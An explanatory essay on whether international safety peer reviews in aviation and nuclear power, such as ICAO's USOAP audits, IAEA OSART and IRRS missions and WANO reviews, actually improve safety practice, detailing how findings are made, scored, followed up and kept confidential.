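# Do international peer review missions raise safety practice in the states that host them?

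## What international safety reviews are and what "raising safety practice" means

International safety reviews are visits in which a team of foreign experts compares a country's safety arrangements with agreed international standards and reports where they fall short. Airlines and nuclear power have the longest record of such reviews, and the oldest programme still running sent out its first team in 1983. The visits often raise safety practice in the host states. Governments and plant operators correct many of the shortfalls that reviewers record, especially where publicity, access to foreign markets or outside help gives them a reason or the means to act. There is less evidence that daily work changes as a result, and even less that the visits themselves prevent accidents.

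### Why states accept foreign reviewers

In both industries, safety is legally a national matter. The contracting states of the *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety* reaffirm in its preamble (reproduced by the Centre for International Law) that responsibility for safety rests with the state that has jurisdiction over the installation. Article 7 leaves safety oversight to each state, which includes making rules, licensing, inspecting and enforcing. Aviation has a similar arrangement under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty that founded the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. Detra (2006) explains in a law thesis, *The Legitimacy of the International Civil Aviation Organization's Universal Safety Oversight Audit*, that every state keeps sovereignty over its airspace and must write flight rules in line with ICAO's standards and enforce them.

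But an accident in one country can harm people in others. The nuclear convention's preamble refers to accidents' "potential for transboundary impacts", and Article 16 requires even a country without reactors to prepare emergency plans if a neighbour's accident could affect it. Airliners carry foreign passengers and fly over foreign towns. An accident can also damage the rest of the industry. WANO, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, says its founders learned from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster that "an event at one plant impacted every plant". Even an operator with an excellent record therefore has a stake in how other operators run their reactors.

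In aviation, it was also unclear which states were complying. A state that cannot meet an ICAO standard must notify ICAO of the difference, but many states neither met the standards nor sent the notice. ICAO's Assembly was already complaining about this in 1956. A government that sent no notice might have been complying fully, or its officials might never have checked, and Detra treats that uncertainty as a main reason for sending auditors.

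States settled on a compromise in which the foreign team enters with the consent of the host (the state, regulator or operator under review), and the host remains responsible for fixing any problems.

### Five programmes and their origins

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) created the Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) programme in 1982, after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in the United States. Each OSART team examines how a single nuclear plant operates. The first team went to the Kori plant in South Korea in August 1983, according to the IAEA's *History of OSART missions*. The agency had sent more than 200 missions by 2020, according to its brochure *Operational Safety Review Team (OSART)* (2020).

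According to World Nuclear News's *Two decades of WANO*, nuclear operators founded WANO in Moscow on 15 May 1989, after the Chernobyl accident, and modelled many of its programmes on those of an American industry body set up after the Three Mile Island accident. Members' staff review one another's plants in strict confidence. They have completed more than 1,000 reviews since the first at Paks, Hungary, in 1992, with each plant visited roughly every four years, World Nuclear News reports in *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*.

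In aviation, the United States acted first, with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) formally setting up its International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) programme in August 1992 after a series of crashes involving foreign airlines. The FAA assesses whether another country's aviation authority meets ICAO standards and places the country in Category 1 if it does and Category 2 if it does not. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, the rating covers the authority, not individual airlines. However, airlines from a Category 2 country cannot start new services to the United States or expand existing ones.

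Other governments agreed that states should meet ICAO's standards but disliked having one country police them. ICAO responded in the mid-1990s with voluntary assessments. According to its *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits*, ICAO carried out 67 within two years, and they confirmed a worldwide problem with safety oversight. A 1997 conference of national aviation chiefs then called for a compulsory scheme, and the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) began on 1 January 1999. To explain the change, ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* points to the rise in accidents during the late 1980s and 1990s, while Detra gives much of the credit to American pressure. These explanations are compatible because the crashes prompted the pressure.

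An Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) team reviews a country's regulator and the laws behind it. According to the IAEA's *IRRS History*, the agency created the service by combining five overlapping reviews of national arrangements for nuclear and radiation safety and security, and the service grew out of a joint mission to Romania in January 2006. In 2018, the IAEA marked the hundredth mission, to Hungary (IAEA, 2018).

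| Programme | Who sends the team | What the team examines | How a visit comes about |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSART | IAEA | Operation of one nuclear plant | The host state asks for it |
| WANO peer review | The operators' own association | Operation of one nuclear plant | Regular visits to members |
| IASA | US FAA | A state's aviation authority | The state's airlines fly, or want to fly, to the United States |
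| USOAP | ICAO | A state's aviation oversight | ICAO sets the schedule and the state signs a standard agreement |
| IRRS | IAEA | A state's nuclear and radiation regulator | The host state asks for it |

### Peer review, audit, inspection and safeguards

People use these four words loosely, and the differences matter for what a visit can achieve.

A peer review is a review by people who do the same job elsewhere, usually by invitation and without power to compel. Pagani's *Peer Review*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, defines it for governments as states systematically examining another state's performance to help it improve and comply with standards. INTOSAI, the world body of state auditors, defines peer review in its *Peer Review Guidelines* (2025) as assessment and advice that peers provide voluntarily, and "not an audit". OSART, IRRS and WANO reviews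 are all peer reviews. The IAEA (2023) describes an OSART mission as a technical exchange of experience at working level and excludes the host's own nationals from the team. OSART teams do not attempt to rate a plant's overall safety, as World Nuclear News notes in *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews*, so mission reports do not give researchers a single score for each plant to compare before and after a visit.

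An audit, such as ICAO's USOAP, judges whether a state meets each requirement on a fixed list. Each USOAP finding, a recorded shortfall that the state must correct, concerns one question on ICAO's list. A state's "effective implementation" score is the percentage of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily. ICAO calls the audits mandatory, but its auditors need the state to sign a memorandum before they can enter, and they cannot fine anyone or ground an airline. IASA assessors also work from a checklist, but the US government, unlike ICAO, controls access to a market that most airlines want.

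In a regulatory inspection, an authority inspects a company over which it has legal power. A national nuclear regulator that finds a breach can suspend, modify or revoke the plant's licence. Visiting foreign experts have no such power, with one exception. European states inspect foreign aircraft parked at their airports, and a 2004 European directive allows them to ground an aircraft whose defects are clearly hazardous. They can do this because the aircraft is on their territory.

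IAEA safeguards inspections are different from safety reviews, although writing on AI often confuses the two, perhaps because the same agency carries out both. The IAEA's *Safeguards explained* describes safeguards as measures by which the agency seeks "to independently verify a State's legal obligation" not to misuse nuclear facilities or divert material from peaceful uses. The VCDNP (2024), a non-proliferation centre in Vienna, quotes the model agreement as giving them the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that material does not go into weapons. A country could account for all its uranium while running a badly maintained reactor, and safeguards inspectors would have nothing to report. Inspectors test a government's declarations because the government might be lying, whereas an OSART reviewer depends on plant staff to talk frankly about what goes wrong. Success in catching diversion is therefore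 poor evidence that peer reviews improve safety, and vice versa.

### From a visit to fewer accidents

For a review to make anyone safer, five things have to happen in order:

1. A team carries out the review.
2. It records findings.
3. The host takes corrective action.
4. Safety practice changes, meaning what regulators and operators actually do as distinct from what their rules say.
5. Safety outcomes improve: fewer accidents, fewer deaths, or fewer of the measured events that precede accidents.

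"Raising safety practice" is the fourth step. Much of the available evidence concerns the third or fifth step because the fourth is the hardest to observe from outside.

In an invented example, auditors find that a country's aviation authority has no written procedure for inspecting airline maintenance. The authority hires a consultant, who writes a good inspection manual, and the director signs it and sends the auditors a copy. The corrective action is formally complete, but the authority has only four inspectors and no travel budget, and none of them ever uses the manual in a hangar. The host has completed the third step but not the fourth. Even if it then finds the money and inspections begin, accidents may not fall, because the main danger in this country was always a mountain airfield with poor weather reports.

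ICAO's figures show a similar pattern to the example. In 2024 states on average satisfied 78.3 per cent of the audit questions about primary aviation legislation, but only 63.1 per cent of those about surveillance of airlines and other licence holders and 57.1 per cent of those about resolving known safety problems. ICAO reports that scores for the five elements covering laws, organisation, staff and guidance rose by an average of 9.6 points in the decade from 2014. Scores for the three covering licensing, surveillance and resolution rose by fewer than 4 points on average. States evidently find it easier to set up a system of oversight than to use it. Even the surveillance score only approximates practice, since auditors base it on the evidence the state can show them.

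The process can also fail earlier, when states do not correct the deficiencies that reviews find. Kotaite (2006) wrote *No room for complacency* as president of ICAO's Council, after six major fatal air accidents in two months of 2005. Kotaite saw the accidents as a reminder that systemic deficiencies auditors had been identifying since 1999 were still there.

The organisations that run reviews tend to skip the later steps. In its 2020 brochure, the IAEA cites operators' strong commitment to addressing OSART issues as an illustration of the missions' effectiveness. That is evidence of corrective action, or of the intention to take it, but a plant can be fully committed to closing its findings and still be no less likely to have an accident. Detra is stricter and treats safer flying as the real test of USOAP, but does not dismiss better oversight as a gain in its own right.

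### What the host would have done anyway

Even if all five steps occur, from the team's visit to a fall in accidents, the visit may not be the cause. The host might have made the same changes without it. This is the counterfactual problem, and it affects nearly every claim about the effect of these programmes.

ICAO's account of its first 25 years of auditing shows how hard it is to separate the effect of audits from other causes. It compares the actual number of fatal accidents from 1975 to 2024 with a projection, calculated by applying the lowest annual accident rate between 1975 and 1999 to each year's air traffic. The actual number is well below the projection. But the projection assumes that without audits the accident rate would never have fallen below that earlier low, which is unlikely because the industry kept buying better aircraft. ICAO credits the audits only "together with other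 contributing factors", including technology.

It is also unclear whether the audits themselves raise scores. Between successive audits in the decade to 2024, scores rose in 50 cases, by about 21 points on average, and fell in 39, by about 15. ICAO attributes the overall gain to the programme. That may be right, but the comparison does not show what the same states would have scored if no auditor had come, and the 39 declines are a reminder that scores change for many reasons. Several programmes also put pressure on the same governments at once. The number of states failing the American assessment fell from 25 in 2004 to 22 in April 2006, but Detra could not say whether this was due to IASA, USOAP, the European aircraft inspections or some combination.

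The effect of voluntary reviews is hard to measure because hosts choose themselves. A government usually requests an IRRS mission two or three years ahead and, under the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Guidelines* (2018), must assess its own regulator before the team arrives. A regulator willing to do that may already be improving. It may also fix its most embarrassing weaknesses before the mission begins. Those repairs are arguably the review's best result, but they won't appear among its findings, so counting corrected findings can understate a mission's effect as well as exaggerate it.

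The effect of reviews is hard to measure by comparing hosts with similar states or plants that had no review, because few exist. ICAO has audited 187 of its 193 member states, and the six it has not audited include Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen, where war would obscure any effect of an audit. WANO's members operate more than 460 reactors, so hardly any commercial plants are outside the system.

Smaller comparisons are still possible. The IAEA's *OSART Guidelines* (2022) distinguish issues that a plant had already identified from the review team's own recommendations and suggestions, and OSART teams record the two separately. If the plant was already working on a problem, fixing it is weak evidence that the visit helped. The evidence is much stronger when managers had left a fault unrepaired for years and then fixed it within months of the team reporting it.

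## How a United Nations aviation audit turns a visit into a score

The effective implementation score makes aviation reviews much easier to study than nuclear ones. Governments may also use it to set their aviation budgets. But the percentage is easy to misread without knowing how ICAO chooses and counts the audit questions.

### How ICAO chooses states

ICAO plans its visits each year instead of working through its members in a fixed order. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, the planners consider a state's earlier results, how much aviation it has and its progress on known deficiencies. They also try to balance regions. ICAO's *Evolution of the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) Continuous Monitoring Approach* (2025) adds accident ratios to these indicators and mentions possible new ones based on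 airport inspections of foreign aircraft and the airline industry's own audits.

A state can request a visit or ask to postpone one. Requests from ten states led to postponements between 2022 and 2024, and ICAO now wants requests to postpone at least 120 days before the visit. If a state keeps delaying, ICAO can send a mandatory information request, which the state has agreed to answer, and may eventually raise a significant safety concern, its most serious type of finding. If security concerns prevent a visit, ICAO may review only documents, as it did for Afghanistan and Iraq, but it does not give a score based on such a review.

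Before an audit, the state assesses itself. Officials mark each question satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable, explain why, and upload evidence. The auditors use these answers to prepare, but the state's own marks do not change its score. ICAO had 114 auditors on its roster at the end of 2024 and depends on member states to lend it experts. So people who do similar jobs in other countries do much of the work, as in a peer review.

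### Eight elements and 790 questions

ICAO divides safety oversight into eight "critical elements", the parts a state needs for a working oversight system. Auditors examine them in eight areas: legislation, organisation, personnel licensing, aircraft operations, airworthiness, accident investigation, air navigation and aerodromes. Each audit question, called a protocol question, belongs to one element and one area. The 2020 edition, which auditors began using in January 2022, has 790 questions. ICAO's *Report on Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach Results* gives the number of questions for each element.

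| Critical element | What the state needs | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Primary legislation | An aviation law that gives inspectors powers and access | 30 |
| 2. Operating regulations | Detailed national rules in line with ICAO's standards | 109 |
| 3. State system and functions | An authority with clear duties, enough staff and enough money | 72 |
| 4. Qualified technical staff | Minimum qualifications, training and training records | 51 |
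| 5. Guidance and tools | Manuals, procedures, equipment and safety-critical information | 130 |
| 6. Licensing and certification | Checks on people and companies before they may operate | 233 |
| 7. Surveillance | Continuing inspection of licence and certificate holders | 113 |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | Timely correction of known problems, by enforcement if necessary | 52 |

ICAO calls elements 1 to 5 "establishment" and elements 6 to 8 "implementation". The list has 392 establishment questions and 398 implementation questions.

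A government can largely meet elements 1 to 5 on paper, by passing a law, publishing regulations and approving manuals. It can also take its regulations from elsewhere. ICAO notes that this has improved states' results on legislation, although 35 per cent of the states that did so have no full process for keeping the borrowed rules up to date. The main exception is staffing, which documents cannot fix. Some 45 per cent of states do not ensure that their authorities can attract and keep enough qualified technical staff.

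Under elements 6 to 8, the authority must prove that it uses its rules. ICAO's *How to Conduct PQ Self-Assessment and Submit/Update Corrective Action Plans (CAPs)* (2024), a set of training slides, includes an example from element 6. The question is whether the authority makes sure that airlines develop training on collision avoidance systems, which warn pilots of nearby aircraft. Auditors verify that inspectors followed their procedures when certifying airlines, then sample the airlines' training manuals, programmes and records.

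The other example, a question under element 8, is whether airworthiness inspectors start a special evaluation or restrict operations when data on the reliability of aircraft and their parts point to falling safety. Auditors ask for examples of action taken. If the authority does not check airlines' reliability programmes at all, it fails the question automatically.

Some authorities seem to prepare more for the audit than for the work of overseeing safety. ICAO reports that in air navigation, inspectors' technical guidance often mirrors the audit questions. Such guidance usually doesn't make clear what an inspector should verify or how, so it gives inspectors little help even though the authority can show it to an auditor.

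### From finding to closure

ICAO's *USOAP* (2026) explains that a state must implement every part of a question, and provide evidence for each, before auditors mark that question satisfactory. ICAO records a finding whenever it cannot obtain enough evidence of compliance, so an authority that inspects its airlines well but keeps poor records can fail. The score can therefore understate safety practice as well as overstate it.

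The state has 45 days to comment on the draft report's findings. After the final report, it submits a corrective action plan for each finding, again within 45 days. The plan must cover every part of the finding and list who will do what, with realistic dates. ICAO then judges whether the plan addresses the finding fully, partly or not at all. Its tracking system sets a date 60 days after the state requests this review.

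The training slides show a plan for the reliability question. By July 2023 the inspectorate had arranged to attend airlines' reliability meetings and had analysed the existing reports. In October, the process for ordering a special evaluation was a quarter complete, and nobody had started to define the possible restrictions on operations. The state would get no credit in its score for the finished steps, because ICAO closes a finding only when the state has resolved every deficiency in it and ICAO has verified the evidence.

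ICAO can verify that a state has fixed an audit finding in two ways. In an ICAO Coordinated Validation Mission, a follow-up mission under USOAP, a team travels to the state to collect and assess evidence. In an off-site validation, specialists review documents without visiting. ICAO limits off-site validation to questions that don't require an on-site check, mostly those about laws, regulations, policies and procedures. A government can therefore close a finding about a missing regulation by uploading the regulation, while a finding about surveillance usually has to wait for a team to visit. ICAO sent only 15 validation missions in the three years to 2024. This probably helps explain why scores for elements 1 to 5 have risen faster than those for elements 6 to 8.

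Validations also tend to raise a state's score or leave it unchanged, because the team re-examines only the questions that the state failed. A full audit reopens the questions that the state passed, so it can also lower the score. ICAO's *Report on the Evolution of the USOAP CMA*, by an expert group that reviewed the programme for the 2019 Assembly, counted 46 audits between 2013 and 2017, two of them first audits. Of the 44 repeat audits, 27 lowered the state's score and 17 raised it. Oversight may have worsened in those 27 cases, or the old scores may have been too generous. Either way, a score that ICAO last updated through a validation deserves more suspicion than one from a recent full audit. ICAO attributed part of the small rise in the global average between 2019 and 2021 to running more validations and fewer audits during the pandemic.

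### What the percentage counts

The formula for effective implementation (EI) is:

EI = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

The score excludes questions that do not apply to a state. A country that builds no aircraft, for example, does not answer questions about aircraft design and manufacturing.

If 700 questions apply to a state and it satisfies 480 of them, its score is 480 ÷ 700 × 100, or 68.6 per cent. If it then closes 30 findings, it satisfies 510 questions and its score rises to 72.9 per cent. The rise would be the same whether the state wrote 30 missing procedures or repaired 30 gaps in its inspection of airlines.

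Every question counts equally, so a subject's weight depends on how many questions ICAO has written about it. Element 8, on resolving known safety problems, has only 52. A state to which all 790 questions applied could fail all 52 and still score 93.4 per cent. The expert group found 13 questions on granting exemptions from the rules and eight on notifying ICAO of differences from its standards, some of them near-repeats. It recommended merging such questions, and ICAO cut the list from 943 to 790. But a shorter list does not solve the basic problem the group described, that the overall score can average out even significant gaps.

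To address this, ICAO took the group's advice and published two more scores for each state alongside the overall one. The implementation score uses the same formula but counts only elements 6 to 8, which the experts considered closer to operational safety. If 350 of the 700 questions in the example fall under those elements and the state satisfies 200 of them, its implementation score is 57.1 per cent. Closing 30 findings about inspections would raise the implementation score to 65.7 per cent, while closing 30 about missing manuals would leave it unchanged, even though the overall score would rise to 72.9 per cent.

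The priority score counts only questions where failure could seriously affect operational safety. The experts suggested choosing about a fifth to a quarter of the list, including the questions most directly tied to significant safety concerns and those where failure could leave safety problems undetected or unresolved. ICAO tells states with a low priority score to deal with the weaknesses urgently.

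These scores are a real but partial improvement. Every question still counts equally within each score, so a state can raise its priority score while leaving its most dangerous gap open. These scores are also less visible than the overall one. ICAO shows them to governments on a restricted dashboard, while its public viewer charts each state's results by technical area.

### How ICAO raises a significant safety concern

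An average score can't show whether a state has an urgent safety problem, so ICAO has a separate procedure for identifying one. A significant safety concern arises when a state lets a company or person use a licence, certificate or other approval without meeting the minimum requirements set by the state and by ICAO's standards, and the result is "an immediate safety risk to international civil aviation". For example, certifying an airline without checking its pilots' training might meet this definition.

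ICAO can identify a concern during an audit, a validation mission or a mandatory information request. A late or incomplete reply to such a request can also lead to one. The concern is only potential at first, and the auditors tell the state about it during the visit. If the state removes the immediate danger, ICAO does not issue the concern.

If the danger remains and ICAO confirms the concern, it gives the full technical details to the state's aviation authority and to all other member states, which can then take their own precautions. The state must report regularly on its progress. ICAO lifts the concern only after validating evidence that the state's emergency measures have worked. A concern that stays unresolved for too long becomes a public red flag.

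The expert group noticed that some states responded to a potential concern by revoking the approvals of the companies involved to avoid it. This ends the immediate risk but doesn't make the authority any better at checking companies, so the danger can return when the authority next issues a certificate. The group wanted ICAO to watch these states more closely and help them build capacity.

ICAO stresses that a concern points to insufficient oversight by the state, and not necessarily to a defect in any airline, airport or aircraft. Some of the companies involved may be safe, but their government has not done enough to find out.

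### What the 2024 questions change

The 2024 edition raises the total from 790 to 851 questions. Auditors have used most of the edition for visits starting after 1 July 2025, but the questions on safety management apply only to visits starting after 1 August 2026, according to ICAO's *Update on USOAP CMA SSP Protocol Questions* (2026).

These newer questions cover safety management systems and State Safety Programmes. A safety management system is a company's routine for finding and controlling its own risks, and ICAO has added questions on how states oversee these systems to five of the existing audit areas. A State Safety Programme is the equivalent for a whole country. It becomes a ninth audit area, with 16 questions and a separate score. ICAO used to assess these programmes on a five-step scale, from "not present and not planned" to effective for years and still improving. Auditors now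 mark each question satisfactory or not, as they do for the rest of the list. This loses some detail, although ICAO intends the marks to reflect how a programme performs and not just whether it exists.

The change should bring the audit somewhat closer to safety practice. Many of the programme questions build on one another, so an auditor can take one of the country's main risks and ask what objective the government set, how it measures progress, what it did and whether it checked the result. The government cannot answer all of these questions with a well-written manual alone. But most questions on the audit's list are still about particular rules, procedures and records. ICAO said in 2025 that it would study ways of judging questions by outcomes.

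The new edition also makes scores harder to compare. In air navigation, ICAO revised 108 of the 122 earlier questions, deleted five and left nine unchanged. A state that has had no USOAP activity since the change still shows results from the previous edition, so two neighbouring states' scores in 2026 may be based on different sets of questions. ICAO also recalculates a state's score when it moves the state to the new edition, so the score can change even if nothing has changed at the aviation authority.

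### What an audit does not examine

ICAO audits governments, not the safety of individual airlines. Auditors may read an airline's training manual, but only to see whether the state's aviation authority checked it properly. An airline can therefore be more or less careful than its state's score suggests. ICAO refers the public to travel advisories from national or regional authorities for information on the safety of particular airlines or airports. The audit of governments is also incomplete, because its questions cover only a sample of ICAO's standards.

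Auditors also see little of what happens between visits. ICAO has called its system "continuous monitoring" since 2013, and it continually collects information from states and other organisations. This information helps ICAO decide where to go next but does not change the score. If a government dismissed half its inspectors a month after an audit, its score would stay the same until ICAO investigated.

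ICAO carried out 36 full audits and six shorter, focused ones from 2022 to 2024. At that rate, it would take more than 13 years to revisit all 187 states it has audited so far, though it visits some far more often than others. The expert group proposed adding visits of one or two days, in which ICAO staff already in the region would recheck a few of the answers that earlier auditors had accepted.

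## How nuclear review missions reach their findings

Nuclear reviewers compare what they see with the IAEA's safety standards, or with WANO's own, and decide as a team which gaps deserve a written finding, whereas ICAO's auditors work through a fixed list of questions. The nuclear reviewers can therefore pick up problems that nobody thought to put on a list, but their findings depend on the team's judgement and on how much the host shows them.

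### Preparing for an OSART mission

The company that runs a plant requests an OSART mission 18 to 24 months ahead, through its national regulator or another government body. The company, the plant or the regulator must commit to paying for it, although the IAEA can draw on its technical cooperation fund for some missions.

Two IAEA officials visit the plant 12 to 18 months before the mission to agree the scope. The agency offers 14 review areas. Ten are standard at a working plant, including leadership, training, maintenance, radiation protection and accident management. Others apply only to some plants, such as those whose operators plan to run them beyond their original lifetime. The host can ask the IAEA to tailor the list. Security is outside the scope, except where a security measure might make the plant less safe or a safety measure might make it less secure.

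The officials also train plant staff in the reviewers' methods, and the plant can send people to observe a mission elsewhere. Staff then assess their own plant against the IAEA's standards. If they find a gap, they can declare it before the mission with an analysis of its causes and an action plan. The visiting team records the gap as a "self-identified issue" if it decides that the gap is real and the plan is reasonable.

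The IAEA supplies the team's leader and deputy. The other reviewers, usually 10 to 13, mostly work for plants or technical support organisations in other countries. The IAEA expects each to have at least ten years' nuclear experience, including five as a supervisor or manager in the area they review, such as maintenance.

### Three weeks at the plant

After a day of training, an opening meeting and a tour, OSART reviewers spend about a week and a half reading documents, interviewing staff and watching people work. They generally spend more than half of the review period in the field. They might look at whether a crew follows its written procedure, colleagues check one another's steps and a supervisor comes to observe. They therefore see some safety practice directly, while ICAO's auditors must infer much of it from records.

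However, staff usually know the reviewers are coming. Reviewers arrange interviews in advance with their "counterparts", the plant employees assigned to each review area. The IAEA acknowledges that interviews are not anonymous and can make staff cautious. It tells reviewers to record no names and to treat what they see as a sign of how the organisation works, not as a judgement on one worker. Staff may still take more care in front of a visitor, so a reviewer who sees a crew ignore a procedure has strong evidence of a bad habit, but learns much less from seeing a crew follow one.

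Each afternoon, reviewers go over the day's facts with their counterparts and try to agree on them. They then take their main concerns to a team meeting, which a senior plant employee attends to correct misunderstandings. The team groups similar facts and describes the underlying problem in one sentence, with the supporting facts and the possible effect on safety. At least one fact must concern actual performance, not just the plant's documents. The team must also cite the paragraph of the IAEA standards that the plant does not fully meet.

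Suppose reviewers see two electricians working without the required procedure and a third using an outdated copy, and then learn that supervisors rarely visit the workshop. They would look for a common problem, perhaps that managers do not insist that workers use procedures, because the plant could correct each case separately and change little. The team's finding would state what should improve and leave the plant to decide how.

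The team grades its findings. It makes a recommendation, worded with "should", when the plant needs to improve something to meet the IAEA's standards. It makes a suggestion, worded with "should consider", when it sees a way to make existing arrangements work better. It also records good practices, which are outstanding and proven arrangements that other plants could copy.

The reviewers agree on the facts with plant staff as they go, so managers will find it hard to dispute those facts at the end. The same process may lead a team to soften or drop a point that the plant resists, and a reader of the final report could not tell that this had happened.

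### Who sees the OSART report, and what happens next

On the last day, the team presents its results to the plant's managers and the regulator. It leaves behind technical notes, which the IAEA treats as restricted. The official report follows once the plant and the regulator have commented on a draft. For the first 90 days, only the IAEA, the host and its regulator normally have access to the report. The IAEA then lifts the restriction unless the host state objects.

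Many hosts publish their reports. The IAEA also keeps a database of unrestricted results from 1991 onwards and shares it with people in the nuclear industry on request, according to its *What happens after an OSART mission?*. But a government can keep an embarrassing report out of both public view and the database, so studies of published OSART results may make hosts look better than they are.

A follow-up mission usually takes place 12 to 18 months after the first visit, and the IAEA's brochure gives about 18 months as typical. A few reviewers, preferably from the original team, return for about a week and put each finding into one of these categories:

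- **Issue resolved:** the plant has dealt with the root cause, and its managers have checked that the problem is gone and should not return.
- **Satisfactory progress to date:** the reviewers are highly confident that the plant will resolve the problem within a reasonable time. Budget commitments, new staff or equipment orders can support this judgement. The category also covers repairs too recent for anyone to know whether they work.
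- **Insufficient progress to date:** the plant's actions and plans do not give the reviewers that confidence.
- **Withdrawn:** circumstances have changed and the finding no longer applies.

The IAEA adds the first two categories together when it reports how well hosts respond, so a closure rate can include issues where the plant is making satisfactory progress but the original hazard remains.

If progress is insufficient on many findings (for example, on more than half when there are ten or more), the IAEA recommends another follow-up a year later, which it can carry out only if invited.

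### How an IRRS mission reviews a regulator

IRRS reviewers use similar methods to assess a country's regulator, but the host has less freedom to choose the scope. Every full mission covers ten core modules, which range from the government's responsibilities to licensing, inspection, enforcement and emergency preparedness. A country that wants to exclude an agency or a type of facility must ask formally. Unless the exclusion is minor, the IAEA then calls the visit a "limited scope" mission, so the government cannot present a review of only its best department as a full one.

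The self-assessment is also a bigger task and can take nine months or more. Officials answer a set of questions for each module, analyse the answers and write an initial action plan. The IAEA describes the mission itself as a peer check on the host's findings. It wants the material at least two months ahead and can postpone the visit if the material is too poor to review.

A senior regulator from another country leads the team, which typically has 12 to 21 international experts. The IAEA selects them in consultation with the host. During a visit of 9 to 15 days, some of them accompany the host's inspectors to sites the regulator licenses, to observe the inspectors rather than assess the sites. They also interview site managers, preferably without the regulator in the room, because a company may hesitate to criticise the authority that controls its licence.

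The review team must make a recommendation whenever it identifies a failure to comply with the IAEA's safety requirements, whether the required arrangements are missing or exist on paper but work badly. Suggestions cover possible improvements where there is no such failure.

The review team specifies who should act on each recommendation. It addresses some to the government, because a regulator can rewrite its own inspection manual but cannot pass a law or increase its own budget. The IAEA tells team leaders to make sure that the recommendations are realistic and that the host understands them. This guidance makes action more likely, but it could also discourage a team from recommending an expensive or politically difficult reform.

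The host receives a preliminary report before the team leaves and can later correct factual errors, but it cannot change the agreed recommendations. The IAEA aims to issue the final report within two months of receiving the host's comments. For the first 90 days, the agency limits distribution to the host, the team and its own staff, although the host may share the report more widely. The IAEA then publishes the report unless the country asks to keep it restricted.

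IRRS follow-up missions normally take place two to four years after the first visit. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to the United Kingdom* (2024) records a one-week visit. Follow-up reviewers leave a finding open, close it, or close it "on the basis of progress made and confidence in effective completion". An IRRS closure rate can therefore include unfinished work, as an OSART figure can. The reviewers apply the standards in force at the time of the first mission, even if the IAEA has since tightened them, to be fair to the host.

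The IAEA recommends a new full mission every ten years. The country decides whether to request one and whether to carry out its action plan.

### WANO's confidential reviews

WANO uses interviews, documents and observation too, but it applies a different standard and keeps the results private. Alexey Kovynev, a former shift supervisor at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, took part in a WANO review in 2013 and described the process in Nuclear Engineering International. Reviewers compare the plant with WANO's "performance objectives and criteria", which Kovynev likens to "a description of an ideal nuclear station". Their findings, called "areas for improvement", are gaps between the plant's performance and excellence, so a plant can receive several even if it follows all its regulator's rules.

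WANO's reviews began as a voluntary pilot programme in 1991, but members must now host them. A team leader with experience at plant-manager level leads up to 25 reviewers from other member organisations. Reviewers need at least five years in the industry and experience as a supervisor or above. The team spends at least ten long working days on site and bases its conclusions mainly on what it observes, including how control-room crews perform in a simulator. It also checks what the plant has done about earlier WANO warnings based on serious events elsewhere.

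At the end of the review, the team presents the main problems to the company's chief executive, who can do more about staffing and money than a plant manager. Staff at WANO's regional centre who were not on the team then check the findings for quality and look for problems that several plants share. They can also send specialists to help fix the problems.

WANO moved towards its four-year cycle after the 2011 Fukushima accident, with a follow-up at the two-year point. Because a plant can deteriorate a good deal in two years, WANO has started collecting data every quarter from all its members' units, more than 400 of them. It tracks about 60 indicators, such as whether a plant's maintenance backlog is growing. Naoki Chigusa, WANO's chief executive, told World Nuclear News that the association chose the indicators by analysing past review reports and events, partly with machine learning, to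 find early signs of serious performance problems.

The monitoring covers both strong and weak units, and WANO uses it to decide which ones may need help. This should bring attention to struggling plants sooner than the four-year cycle would. Outsiders cannot tell how often the warnings are right, or what WANO does when a company ignores one.

### What confidentiality buys and what it costs

Only the host company and WANO's regional centres receive the report of a WANO review. WANO tells third parties nothing about its reviews. A plant invites the review team independently of any demand from its regulator.

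Kovynev defends this privacy because reviewers depend on the people who do a plant's daily work, and those people talk more freely when they trust the reviewers. If the exchanges became public, WANO might receive less information, and of lower quality. This is plausible, since a technician who admits that the night shift skips a test takes a bigger risk if the admission may reach a newspaper or the regulator. But the argument rests on a practitioner's judgment rather than measurement. One way to test it would be to compare WANO and OSART findings from the same plant at about the same time, but outsiders cannot see WANO's findings.

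Because the findings are secret, people who live near a plant or in a neighbouring country cannot learn what the reviewers found or whether the company fixed it. Researchers cannot check whether plants with many serious findings later improve. Secrecy also removes a source of pressure, because a company that neglects its findings has to answer only to WANO and its fellow operators, not to voters or journalists.

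To protect workers, OSART teams keep individuals anonymous and restrict access to their working notes, and the IAEA delays publication of the report. Reviewers can evidently publish findings about a plant without exposing the people who supplied the facts. Nobody outside WANO can say whether OSART teams hear less than WANO teams do. When the public has to rely on a review, OSART's arrangement is a better model than WANO's, although the state's right to block publication weakens it.

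### States that review one another's reports

The IAEA sends review missions only to states that invite them. The Convention on Nuclear Safety legally requires every party to submit to review, but that review is mostly of documents. The convention had 98 parties in April 2026, according to the UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026).

Each party writes a national report on how it meets its treaty obligations. Other parties read it and send written questions and comments. Delegations then meet in Vienna at least once every three years to discuss the reports in "country groups". When the parties designed the process in the 1990s, they considered groups with up to seven or eight nuclear countries each, so that every report would be read in detail. The IAEA explained at the time that parties could also question reports from outside their group.

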